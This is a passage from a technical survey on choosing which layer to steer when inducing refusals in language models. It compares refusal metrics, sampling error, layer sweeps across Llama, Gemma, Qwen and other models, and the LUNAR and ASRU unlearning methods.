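Strong steering can produce text that none of these measures handles well. In the Llama 3.1 replication, rescaling the steering vector to a length of 20 made the model repeat the word "prohibited" to the end of every reply.

None of Arditi and colleagues' 12 phrases would match this text, so its refusal rate would be zero. With a list that included "prohibited", the rate would be 100%. The refusal score would probably be very low if the first token was "prohibited", but high if the model began with "I" and broke down afterwards. A judge limited to "refusal" or "answer" might well choose refusal, since the user gets no help.

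There is some evidence that the measures diverge on broken text. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the keyword classifier's agreement with a judge model fell to 60% and 50% at high steering strengths. The classifier scored repetitive text as zero.

Researchers therefore check coherence separately. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count a steered reply as a success only if it is both a refusal and coherent. With $M_i = 1$ when reply $i$ is a refusal and $Q_i = 1$ when it is coherent (and 0 otherwise), the success rate over $n$ replies is

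$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i Q_i$$

Khan and colleagues remove broken replies before they compute the refusal rate. Their filter removes replies that have fewer than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, or are extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At one layer, it removed about 24% of the data.

The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose steering at some layer produces 50 coherent refusals, 10 answers and 40 broken replies. The success rate defined by Wang and colleagues is 50%. If the researcher removes the broken replies first, the refusal rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%. The lower figure is more useful for choosing a layer, because a user would receive the broken replies too.

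A judge may also give no verdict. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers writing style across layers and strengths, the judge gave no rating for any of the text from some of the most extreme settings. A researcher who drops missing ratings could overlook the worst failures.

The refusal score is still useful for narrowing a long list of layers to a few. But it covers only the first token of each reply, so someone should read full replies from the remaining layers before choosing one.

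### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, the refusal rate comes from a limited sample of prompts. If the model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed share to 1.96 above it. If the model refuses 24 of 32 prompts, the share is 75% and the standard error is

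$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{32}} \approx 0.077$$

The interval therefore runs from about 60% to 90%. Another layer with 21 refusals, or 66%, could easily be just as good. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

When two layers are tested on the same prompts, it is better to compare them prompt by prompt. If one layer induces 24 refusals, including all 21 induced by the other, the layers differ on only three prompts. If each of those three prompts were equally likely to favor either layer, all three would favor the layer with 24 refusals one time in eight.

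The standard error formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the model refuses all 32 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if no uncertainty remained. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that works better in these cases. For the 99 refusals out of 100 in the Llama 3.1 replication, it runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%.

Wang and colleagues sample three replies per prompt, so 50 prompts yield 150 replies. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they add less information than the same number of replies to different prompts. Using $n = 150$ in the formula would therefore usually make the interval too narrow.

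None of these intervals accounts for counting errors. In the replication, the phrase list flagged 15 of 100 unsteered replies as refusals, which gives an interval of about 8% to 22%, but none of the 100 replies was a refusal.

### Choosing and reporting on different prompts

Sampling error also makes the highest-scoring layer look better than it is. Suppose that ten layers all have a true refusal rate of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 32 prompts. By chance, some layers will score above 70% and others below. If these errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 82% on average. On new prompts, the layer with that score would average about 70%.

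The effect grows with the number of settings. If the researcher also tries five steering strengths at each layer, there are 50 combinations, and the best would show about 87% even if all were equally good. Errors at neighbouring layers are probably related, which would reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report the refusal rate on another. Wang and colleagues choose both layer and strength on validation prompts, then measure the result on test prompts. Arditi and colleagues use three separate sets, one to compute the steering vectors, one to choose among them and one to report the results. Computing the vectors on a separate set matters because a vector may fit peculiarities of the prompts used to compute it.

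Testing the chosen layer on new prompts corrects its reported refusal rate. But if several layers have similar true refusal rates, the layer chosen using a small validation set may still be slightly worse than its neighbours.

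## Layer sweeps with steering applied while the model runs

The most direct way to choose an intervention layer is to steer at each candidate layer in turn and count the refusals. In the sweeps covered here, the researcher adds the steering vector during each run and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### The procedure

A basic sweep needs a model with $L$ layers, a fixed steering strength $\alpha$ and three sets of prompts that do not overlap.

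1. Run the model on the first set, which contains both refused and answered prompts, and record the activations at every layer. Compute the difference in means $v^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$.
2. Pick one candidate layer $l$. For each prompt in the second set, add $\alpha v^{(l)}$ to the residual stream at that layer only, and let the model write its reply.
3. Classify the replies and calculate the refusal rate.
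4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other candidate layer, using the same prompts.
5. Choose the layer with the highest refusal rate, and measure the rate again on the third set.

If the second set has $n$ prompts, and $M_j(l) = 1$ when the model refuses prompt $j$ while steered at layer $l$ (and 0 otherwise), then

$$R(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j(l), \qquad l^* = \arg\max_{l} R(l)$$

where $R(l)$ is the refusal rate at layer $l$ and $l^*$ is the intervention layer.

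Researchers often fill the second set with harmless prompts, nearly all of which the unsteered model answers. Others use harmful prompts that the unsteered model still answers, which is closer to the intended use of steering.

Step 1 takes little compute, because a single run on a prompt yields the activations at all layers. Step 2 takes most of the compute, and the amount multiplies if the strength varies too. Wang and colleagues sweep layers and strengths together on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Ten strengths at each of 32 layers would make 320 settings, each with its own set of replies.

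The basic sweep also measures the steering vector at the same layer where it adds it, so a failure at layer 3 could come from either step. Varying the two layers independently in a 32-layer model would mean testing 1,024 combinations instead of 32.

### Induced refusal as a pass mark

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues set the pattern for later work with a study of 13 models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They chose a token position as well as a layer, computing a vector in every layer at each template token after the user's instruction. Five positions in an 80-layer model would give 400 candidate vectors.

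They compared the vectors on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, after dropping harmless instructions that the model already tended to refuse. Because they used the refusal score, the whole selection took only about an hour even for the largest models.

Arditi and colleagues kept a vector only if it produced a positive mean refusal score when added as the model ran on the harmless prompts, came from the first 80% of layers, and did not have large side effects on harmless prompts. From the remaining vectors, they chose the one that worked best for the opposite purpose, making the model less likely to refuse.

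The chosen vector therefore only had to induce refusal, and a vector from another layer might have induced more. In Llama 3 70B, the chosen vector gave a mean score of only 0.126. If every prompt had that score, the probability of a refusal opening would be about 53%. In Llama 3 8B, the mean score was 7.681, and the same calculation gives a probability above 99.9%. Both vectors met the requirement, but only the Llama 3 8B vector clearly induces refusal strongly.

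The 80% cutoff excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector can act almost directly on the next-token scores. Because those layers could not be selected, these results are not evidence against steering there. In Qwen 72B, the selected layer was 62 of 80, and layer 63 was the last one allowed.

Cheng and colleagues kept the filters but gave induced refusal half the weight in the ranking. They first passed each mean score $s$ through the logistic function,

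$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

which turns log-odds back into a probability. Two layers that both make refusal nearly certain thus come out almost level on this half of the ranking, and the other half decides between them.

They applied this procedure to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Without steering, these models refused at most 1% of harmless test prompts, according to phrase matching. With steering, they refused 100%, 97% and 98.5% respectively. No other layer could do much better on that measure, but many might do equally well. The same is true of the Llama 3.1 8B replication, where the model refused 99 times out of 100.

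### Every layer of Llama 2

Ali and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B at each layer in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the refusing answer to multiple-choice questions about dangerous requests. In all three sizes, the effect peaked at about 0.4 of the model's depth, which would be around layer 13 of 32, layer 16 of 40 and layer 32 of 80.

Steering towards refusal had less effect than steering away from it in all three models. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already pushed these chat models most of the way towards refusing, which left little room for more. If so, their test makes it hard to find the best layer. A model that already picks the refusing answer 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points at any layer, and several good layers may all reach that limit. Testing on harmless prompts avoids this problem because it leaves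 more room for refusal to increase.

The peaks in the two directions were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and at the same layer in the 70B model. This mildly supports the ranking that Arditi and colleagues used, since a layer that works well in one direction seems likely to be close to the best layer for the other.

The effect also shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues summarised this with a curve, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the peak effect:

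$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The fitted curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline occurs between the two smaller models, and the fivefold increase in size from 13B to 70B makes almost no difference. The curve has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to three models. Such a curve can usually fit any three declining points, so the good fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential or that it holds for a fourth model.

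They attribute the decline to the additional computation a larger model does after the intervention, which overwhelms the vector. Another possibility is that the same raw strength is a weaker push in a larger model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a 2026 audit of steering experiments, points out that this can happen because the norm of the residual stream grows with model size.

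The results of Arditi and colleagues do not fit a steady decline with model size either. Their chosen vectors gave mean refusal scores of 5.9 in Llama 2 7B, 2.8 in the 13B model and 5.2 in the 70B model. They did not choose the layers for these vectors to maximise the score, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that size alone does not make a model hard to steer into refusing.

### Sweeps that count written refusals

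Multiple-choice answers are a convenient measure, but people who steer models usually care about the text the model writes. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, swept part of Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised MLPs. The test prompts were harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered. Kompella and Mahajan added a harmfulness vector at every step of generation, always at strength 4, and counted how many of the answers turned into refusals:

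| Layer | Relative depth | Answers turned into refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 14 | 0.74 | 29% |

Layers 5 to 10 all worked well, and the differences between them may be noise. A separate experiment at layer 10, also at strength 4, gave a rate of 65% (95% interval 50% to 78%), compared with 80% in the sweep. If repeating one setting can move the result by 15 points, layer 8's 6-point lead over layer 5 is weak evidence that it is better. The fall to 29% is much too large to be noise of this kind.

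Kompella and Mahajan take the fall as a sign that layers around 11 and 12 determine whether the model refuses or answers, and that adding the vector after that is too late to change the outcome. They may be right, but because the steering strength was fixed, there is another possible explanation, discussed below.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, ran a sweep to set up activation steering as a baseline for their weight-editing method. For five of their six models, they searched for a range of layers and a strength that produced refusals on at least 90% of harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, they took both settings from earlier work. The ranges span from 7 layers in the smallest model to 18 in two of the larger ones, so they identify a workable region rather than a single best layer.

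On the test prompts, the steered models refused between 39.4% and 92.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the type of harm. They also refused between 22.2% and 68.0% of harmless requests, which is not very surprising because the search had a target for refusing harmful prompts but no penalty for refusing harmless ones.

Marshall and colleagues chose layers by inspection for ten models, including Llama 3 70B. Steering at a badly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense. For Llama 3 8B, they chose layer 15. Their choice is hard to reproduce exactly, but reading the replies does catch incoherent text.

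Researchers also disagree about how to define the best layer. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports testing every layer in each of its models, including Qwen2.5 14B, and choosing the one with the most balanced effect in both steering directions. That rule would not select a layer that is excellent at causing refusals but poor at suppressing them. Others skip the sweep. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, adds the refusal vector at a fixed 36% of the model's depth.

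### The chosen layers compared

The table below gives the chosen layers, with relative depth (layer number divided by total layers) in brackets. Raj chose layers based on multiple-choice answers, using a search described later. The entries for Ali and colleagues come from their rough figure of 0.4, and the entry for Sarvam-30B is the best of the five layers above.

| Model | Total layers | Arditi and colleagues | Other studies |
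|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 14 (0.44) | 13 (0.41), Raj; about 13 (0.4), Ali and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 26 (0.65) | about 16 (0.4), Ali and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 21 (0.26) | about 32 (0.4), Ali and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 12 (0.38) | 15 (0.47), Marshall and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 25 (0.31) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | – | 13 (0.41), Raj; 17–24 (0.53–0.75), Kasliwal and colleagues |
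| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | – | 6–12 (0.38–0.75), Kasliwal and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | – | 12 (0.43), Cheng and colleagues; 12–19 (0.43–0.68), Kasliwal and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | – | 13 (0.41), Raj |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 10 (0.56) | – |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 14 (0.50) | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | – | 15 (0.58), Cheng and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | – | 18–35 (0.43–0.83), Kasliwal and colleagues |
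| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | – | 17–27 (0.50–0.79), Kasliwal and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | – | 18–35 (0.38–0.73), Kasliwal and colleagues |
| Qwen 1.8B | 24 | 15 (0.63) | – |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 17 (0.53) | – |
| Qwen 14B | 40 | 23 (0.58) | – |
| Qwen 72B | 80 | 62 (0.78) | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | – | 18 (0.64), Raj |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | – | 20 (0.56), Cheng and colleagues |
| Yi 6B | 32 | 20 (0.63) | – |
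| Yi 34B | 60 | 37 (0.62) | – |
| Sarvam-30B | 19 | – | 8 (0.42), Kompella and Mahajan |

The studies' results agree most closely for Llama 2 7B. Layer 14 in Arditi and colleagues' numbering is the same point in the model as layer 13 in Raj's. The researchers found it using different prompts and selection rules, which makes the agreement more convincing.

The agreement disappears in the two larger Llama 2 models. Arditi and colleagues chose a layer about ten layers later than Ali and colleagues' peak for the 13B model, and about ten layers earlier than their peak for the 70B model. The two kinds of vector may work best at different depths, or the curve may have a broad peak, as in Sarvam-30B, so that small differences in the prompts or the scoring rule decide which layer scores highest.

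The single-layer choices also differ by model family. Those for Llama and Mistral models lie between 0.26 and 0.47 of depth, except in Llama 2 13B, while those for Gemma, Qwen and Yi lie at 0.50 or later. Raj found the same contrast using one procedure for every model. The refusal layer was 13 in all three 32-layer models but 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5, and the other six behaviours also peaked later in Qwen2.5. Applying the 0.4 rule from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5 7B would mean steering at layer 11, seven layers before the one Raj found.

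These studies cover models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, but the results at around 70 billion are for old models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first generation of Qwen). The 2026 sweeps described here used models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, plus Sarvam-30B.

### Equal strength is not an equal push

Activations differ in size from layer to layer, which complicates all of these comparisons because a sweep at a fixed strength changes the steering's strength relative to the activations as well as the layer.

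The size grows with depth because the residual stream is a running sum. Let $x_n$ be the stream after $n$ attention and MLP outputs $h_t$, and suppose for simplicity that all the outputs have the same length $a$ and point in unrelated directions, so that they are roughly at right angles to one another. Then

$$\|x_n\|^2 \approx \sum_{t=1}^{n}\|h_t\|^2 = n a^2, \qquad \|x_n\| \approx a\sqrt{n}$$

and the stream at layer 28 is twice as long as at layer 7. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the sum by $\sqrt{n}$ to stop this growth, but many models have no such correction.

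In real models, the residual stream can grow far less smoothly than the square-root rule predicts. In one model with two billion parameters, Khan and colleagues measured a typical length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. That is an increase of about 150%, while the rule would predict about 4%.

Differences in the residual stream's length between layers can mislead a sweep. Suppose the outcome depends only on the steering vector's length relative to the stream's: 5% has no effect, 20% gives clean refusals, and 80% gives broken text. The stream has length 50 at layer 8 and 200 at layer 24. By construction, neither layer is better.

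A researcher who adds a vector of length 10 at both layers pushes by 20% at layer 8 and by 5% at layer 24, and concludes that layer 8 is the right place. Another researcher, using a vector of length 40, pushes by 80% at layer 8 and by 20% at layer 24, and concludes that layer 24 is. Both sets of measurements are sound, but the conclusions differ because of the choice of strength.

In the Sarvam-30B sweep, the fall to 29% at layer 14 may be partly due to a weaker push relative to the residual stream. Strength 4 was about 27% of the stream's norm at layer 10, and the norm was probably larger at layer 14. A second sweep with the relative push held constant would show how much of the fall this explains.

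Raw strengths are even less comparable across models. Kasliwal and colleagues used 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 30 for Gemma 2 9B and 1,800 for both Gemma 3 models. These differences alone don't show how much each model resists steering, because the strength needed depends on the length of the vectors and of the activations.

### Measuring strength relative to the stream

Raj's measure of relative strength, $\eta$, has a simple formula. Let $m_l$ be the length of the steering vector at layer $l$ (Raj rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours to their average length at that layer) and let $r_l$ be the average length of the unsteered stream there. Then

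$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_l}{r_l}$$

With a vector of length 12, a stream of average length 80 and a strength of 1.5, $\eta$ is 0.225, so the push is 22.5% of the stream's average length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push to each token's own activation. Its sweeps run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each step is the same fraction of the activation at every layer and in every model.

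*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how fear-related vectors affect a model's judgement of hazards, defines one unit of steering strength as the length of the difference in means rather than the length of the stream. At the layers in question, that difference was 33 to 59 long, while the stream was 244 to 391 long. A push as long as the stream would have been about seven times the measured difference, enough to produce garbled text.

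Arditi and colleagues implicitly used this second yardstick by adding the raw difference in means at strength 1. At every layer, this moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. This is a reasonable way to treat layers equally, though the size of the added vector relative to the residual stream may still vary a good deal between layers.

No method of scaling steering strength guarantees equal effects across layers. Khan and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to the length of the residual stream, which made the vector at layer 24 about 2.5 times as large as the one at layer 22, and steering at layer 24 produced incoherent text. They were steering single learned features and not refusal in particular, but the same problem applies to refusal, since a fraction of the stream's length that is safe at one layer can ruin the text two layers later. Trying several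 strengths at every layer and comparing each layer at its best, as Wang and colleagues do, is more robust but takes many more runs.

One result suggests that middle layers keep an advantage even when the relative push is equal. Raj steered four models at seven depths from 0.25 to 0.75, with $\eta$ fixed at 0.20, and measured how much a vector for one behaviour changed each of the others. The average change was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. The test is indirect because it measures side effects and pools all seven behaviours, but it removes the main confound, and its peak is close to the one Ali and colleagues found.

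### A coarse search, then a fine one

Raj's layer selection is a compromise between a single-strength sweep and a full grid. Raj used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For refusal, 275 question pairs were used to build the vectors, 92 for layer selection and 91 for the final test.

The coarse stage steers at every layer with strengths of +1 and −1 and finds the layer where the two results differ most. The fine stage takes the nine layers centred on that one and tries strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each layer, it adds the largest gain in one direction to the largest gain in the other, then selects the layer with the highest total. In a 32-layer model, the two stages test 136 combinations of layer and nonzero strength, compared with 256 for the full grid. Because the fine stage searches only around the layer found by the coarse stage, the method could miss a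 layer that responds only at strength 2.

With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength under a limit on lost ability. The steered model's accuracy on three standard benchmarks (MMLU, a science test and a test of common sense) could fall by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases:

| Allowed loss | Cases with any usable strength | Cases that held up on new data |
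|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

A case held up if the behaviour still shifted and accuracy stayed within the limit. The shift rarely disappeared. Across all the chosen settings, it averaged 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the test data, so selection had barely inflated it. Random vectors of the same length produced almost no shift. At least under the strictest limit, cases usually failed because accuracy fell too far on new questions.

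Steering also harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, though the sample was small and most individual drops were within the margin of error. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this loss increased closely with $\eta$. A layer that needs a smaller relative push for the same number of refusals is therefore probably the better choice, but refusal counts alone are not enough to identify it.

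The finding that most complicates layer selection is that the vectors, layers and strengths that had reliably shifted the multiple-choice answers did not make the models refuse more when they wrote their own replies. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts on refusal, and a judge model rated the replies from 0 to 4. The average rating was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering towards refusal.

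The accuracy limit kept the steering strengths in that test modest, and the models already refused many of the prompts. Stronger steering might have worked. Arditi and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues did get models to refuse in free text, using vectors built from ordinary instructions and added at every token. But Ali and colleagues also relied on multiple-choice answers, so their peak at 0.4 of the model's depth may not be the peak for free-text refusals. A researcher who wants free-text refusals should run at least the last stage of the sweep on free-text replies.

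## Choosing a layer for unlearning: LUNAR and ASRU

Adding a steering vector while the model runs doesn't change its weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the vector and recover the private information. To prevent this, two unlearning methods train the activation shift into the weights of a single layer. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUNAR for text models. Guang and colleagues built on it in ASRU, which works on models that also take images. In both methods, the researcher chooses the layer before training.

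### Storing the vector in one matrix

LUNAR needs a forget set $D_f$, such as the questions about one contract, and a reference set of prompts that the model already declines. The reference prompts can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. The steering vector $r^{(l)}$ is the usual difference in means, the average activation at layer $l$ on the reference set minus the average on the forget set.

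Let $a^{(l)}(x)$ be the original activation for prompt $x$. Training should shift the forget set by this vector at every token position and leave the retain set $D_r$ where it was. The target is therefore $a^{(l)}(x) + r^{(l)}$ for forget prompts and $a^{(l)}(x)$ for retained ones. If $t^{(l)}(x)$ is the target and $\hat{a}^{(l)}(x)$ the activation of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{a}^{(l)}(x) - t^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2$$

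LUNAR reduces this loss by training only one matrix, the down-projection matrix $W$ of an MLP. The MLP expands a token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the result by $W$ to bring it back to the length of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, $W$ turns 11,008 numbers into 4,096, so it has about 45 million weights, less than 1% of the model.

Nothing nonlinear happens inside the MLP after $W$, which makes the fit an ordinary linear regression. Let $H$ have one row per token, holding the numbers that enter $W$, and let the matching row of $A$ hold the output we want from the MLP. For tokens in the forget set that is the original output plus $r$, and for retained tokens it is the original output. Shen and colleagues minimise

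$$\|HW - A\|_2^2 + \gamma\|W\|_2^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $(H^\top H + \gamma I)W = H^\top A$, and hence the closed-form solution

$$\hat{W} = (H^\top H + \gamma I)^{-1}H^\top A$$

The term $\gamma I$ guarantees that the inverse exists even when there are fewer tokens than columns in $H$. It also pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their original values, so with a small data set the formula would erase much of what the matrix did for inputs unlike the training examples. In practice, Shen and colleagues use gradient descent because inverting such a large matrix takes a lot of computation. Starting the descent from the original weights also avoids that erasure.

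A small change to the penalty shows what the training does to the model. Suppose that we penalise the distance from the original matrix $W_0$, using $\gamma\|W - W_0\|_2^2$. The targets differ from the original outputs only by $r$, and only in the forget rows, so the solution simplifies to

$$W = W_0 + u\,r^\top, \qquad u = (H^\top H + \gamma I)^{-1}\sum_{i \in \text{forget}} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the row of $H$ for token $i$, written as a column. For any token with MLP input $h$, the output changes by $(h \cdot u)\,r$. The edited layer therefore adds the same steering vector to every token, at a strength $h \cdot u$ that varies between tokens. Plain gradient descent from $W_0$ leads to an update of the same form.

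Suppose each token's input has only two numbers, (1, 2) for a forget token and (1, 0) for a retained one. Without a penalty, $u = (0, 0.5)$, which gives strength 1 for the forget token and 0 for the retained one. A new token with input (1, 1) gets strength 0.5. Half the vector may be too little to cause a refusal if the token belongs to a reworded version of a forgotten question, or too much if it belongs to a harmless question about the same company.

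Training therefore requires, as steering at run time does not, that the inputs to the layer's MLP differ enough between the forget and retain sets for one matrix to change the outputs for the forget set and leave those for the retain set nearly unchanged. A layer could yield many refusals in a sweep and still separate the sets badly, and neither LUNAR nor ASRU checks for this when choosing the layer. LUNAR did separate them in Llama 2 7B. The average distance between activations before and after training was 0.010 for forget prompts at layer 19, where Shen and colleagues intervened, and grew to 0.052 by layer 32. For retained prompts it never exceeded 0.001.

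The matrix also controls only the MLP's contribution to the stream. The stream after the layer is $\tilde{x} + m$, where $m$ is the MLP output and $\tilde{x}$ is everything that earlier layers and this layer's attention have added. Raising $m$ by $r$ raises the whole stream by $r$, so one matrix can add the full vector. But it cannot remove anything from $\tilde{x}$, so a private detail that is already there remains when the edited layer adds a push towards refusal.

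Guang and colleagues use the same closed form, but they describe the targets as shifted activations of the residual stream, not of the MLP. If this description is taken literally, the MLP would learn to output the whole stream plus the vector, and the layer would then add $\tilde{x}$ a second time, so the formula works only if $\tilde{x}$ is subtracted from the targets. Their training algorithm avoids the problem because it measures the loss on the stream and adjusts the matrix by gradient descent.

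### Scoring a layer by the reason for refusing

LUNAR's layer selection comes after the vectors and before the training, while the model's weights are still frozen. Shen and colleagues collect replies to the forget set at each candidate layer and turn every reply into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They then compute two cosine similarities. The first, $s_1$, compares the replies with a list of wanted ones, such as an apology for having no access to the information. The second, $s_2$, compares them with refusals on unrelated grounds, such as danger or unethical content. The chosen layer is

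$$l^* = \arg\max_l \big(s_1(l) - s_2(l)\big)$$

Shen and colleagues designed this score because they distrusted those that needed less computation. Matching stock phrases does not check whether the rest of the reply makes sense. The probability that a reply begins with "I" was a worse measure in their trials, because raising it could produce gibberish made of repeated "I"s. A sweep that maximised such a score could therefore select a layer at which the model no longer writes sentences.

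Subtracting $s_2$ matters most when the reference set consists of harmful requests. A vector built from such requests may make the model decline a question about a delivery date by saying that answering would be unethical. A phrase list would count that as a perfect refusal. Suppose layer A scores 0.70 on $s_1$ and 0.60 on $s_2$, while layer B scores 0.60 and 0.25. Layer A's replies are closer to the wanted replies, but they are nearly as close to the wrong ones. LUNAR therefore picks layer B, where the difference $s_1 - s_2$ is 0.35, over layer A, where it is 0.10.

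Because the score is an average, it does not show how many questions the model still answers. It also depends on the two lists of example replies, which someone has to write. But for knowledge refusals, where the stock phrases from safety research often fail, it measures something much closer to the goal.

These are the layers that Shen and colleagues chose, next to those from the earlier single-layer refusal studies of the same models:

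| Model | Total layers | LUNAR | Studies of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 19 (0.59) | 13–14 (0.41–0.44) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 16 (0.50) | 12–15 (0.38–0.47) |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 14 (0.50) |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 21 (0.75) | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 16 (0.57) | 18 (0.64) |

LUNAR's layer is later in three of the four models that allow a comparison, by as much as five or six layers in Llama 2 7B. Perhaps recognising a particular contract takes more layers than recognising a harmful request, but the gap could also come from differences in the scoring rule or the prompts.

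### LUNAR's results on PISTOL

PISTOL is a set of 20 invented contracts between companies with random names, each with 20 questions and short answers. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned models on all the contracts and then tried to make them unlearn one. They measured ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the reply, and combined the results for forgotten and retained questions in a deviation score:

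$$DS = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1 - K)^2}$$

Here $F$ is the recall on the forget set, ideally 0, and $K$ is the recall on the retain set, ideally 1. Lower scores are better. Llama 2 7B scores 7.8, with $F = 0.007$ and $K = 0.922$. Nearly all of that score comes from retained questions that the model now answers slightly worse.

| Model | Forget recall | Retain recall | Deviation score, LUNAR | Best other unlearning method | Retrained without the contract |
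|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.027 | 0.926 | 7.8 | 21.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.063 | 1.000 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.017 | 0.943 | 5.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.147 | 0.955 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 28.0 |

In the first four models, the strongest competing method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". In Qwen2.5, it was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which only makes the original answers less likely.

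In the last column, a model retrained without the contract has a far worse deviation score than LUNAR, even though it has nothing to forget. The retrained model guesses, and some of its guesses share words with the correct answer. For example, "Customer" is an easy guess when the question is who pays for shipping. The LUNAR model scores better because it declines to guess. Refusing therefore improves the deviation score more than not knowing the answer does, so the score suits someone who wants refusals but is a doubtful measure of unlearning.

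The paper's headline improvement of 2.9 to 11.7 times depends on the model and on the method LUNAR is compared with. The lower figure is relative to DPO on Llama 2, and the higher one is relative to the weakest method on Gemma. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, LUNAR and DPO were almost equal on Llama 2 7B, at 14.9 and 15.2.

Shen and colleagues also report a control score, which measures how similar the model's replies are to a set of desirable ones. In Llama 2 7B, LUNAR scored 0.677 and DPO scored 0.524. The gap was smaller in Gemma, where LUNAR scored 0.701 and DPO scored 0.692. The comparison somewhat favours LUNAR, because its layer selection maximises almost the same quantity.

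After unlearning, Llama 2's accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most one percentage point, and rewording the forgotten questions brought back almost none of the answers. Unlearning a second contract afterwards had a larger side effect, lowering Llama 2's recall on retained questions from 0.922 to 0.848. All of these results come from models edited at the chosen layer, so they do not show how much worse a neighbouring layer would have been.

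### ASRU's vector towards unseen faces

Guang and colleagues tested ASRU mainly on MLLMU-Bench, which has questions about 500 fictional people, with photographs, and 153 real celebrities. The models were LLaVA-1.5 7B and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. They fine-tuned each model on the fictional profiles so that it had something to unlearn, then selected 5%, 10% or 15% of the material as the forget set.

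For the reference set, Guang and colleagues paired synthetic faces with questions about private matters. They measure the steering vector at the last token and train one down-projection matrix with a loss much like LUNAR's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big\|\hat{a}(x) - a(x) - \alpha v\big\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big\|\hat{a}(x) - a(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ is new here, since LUNAR always adds the full difference in means.

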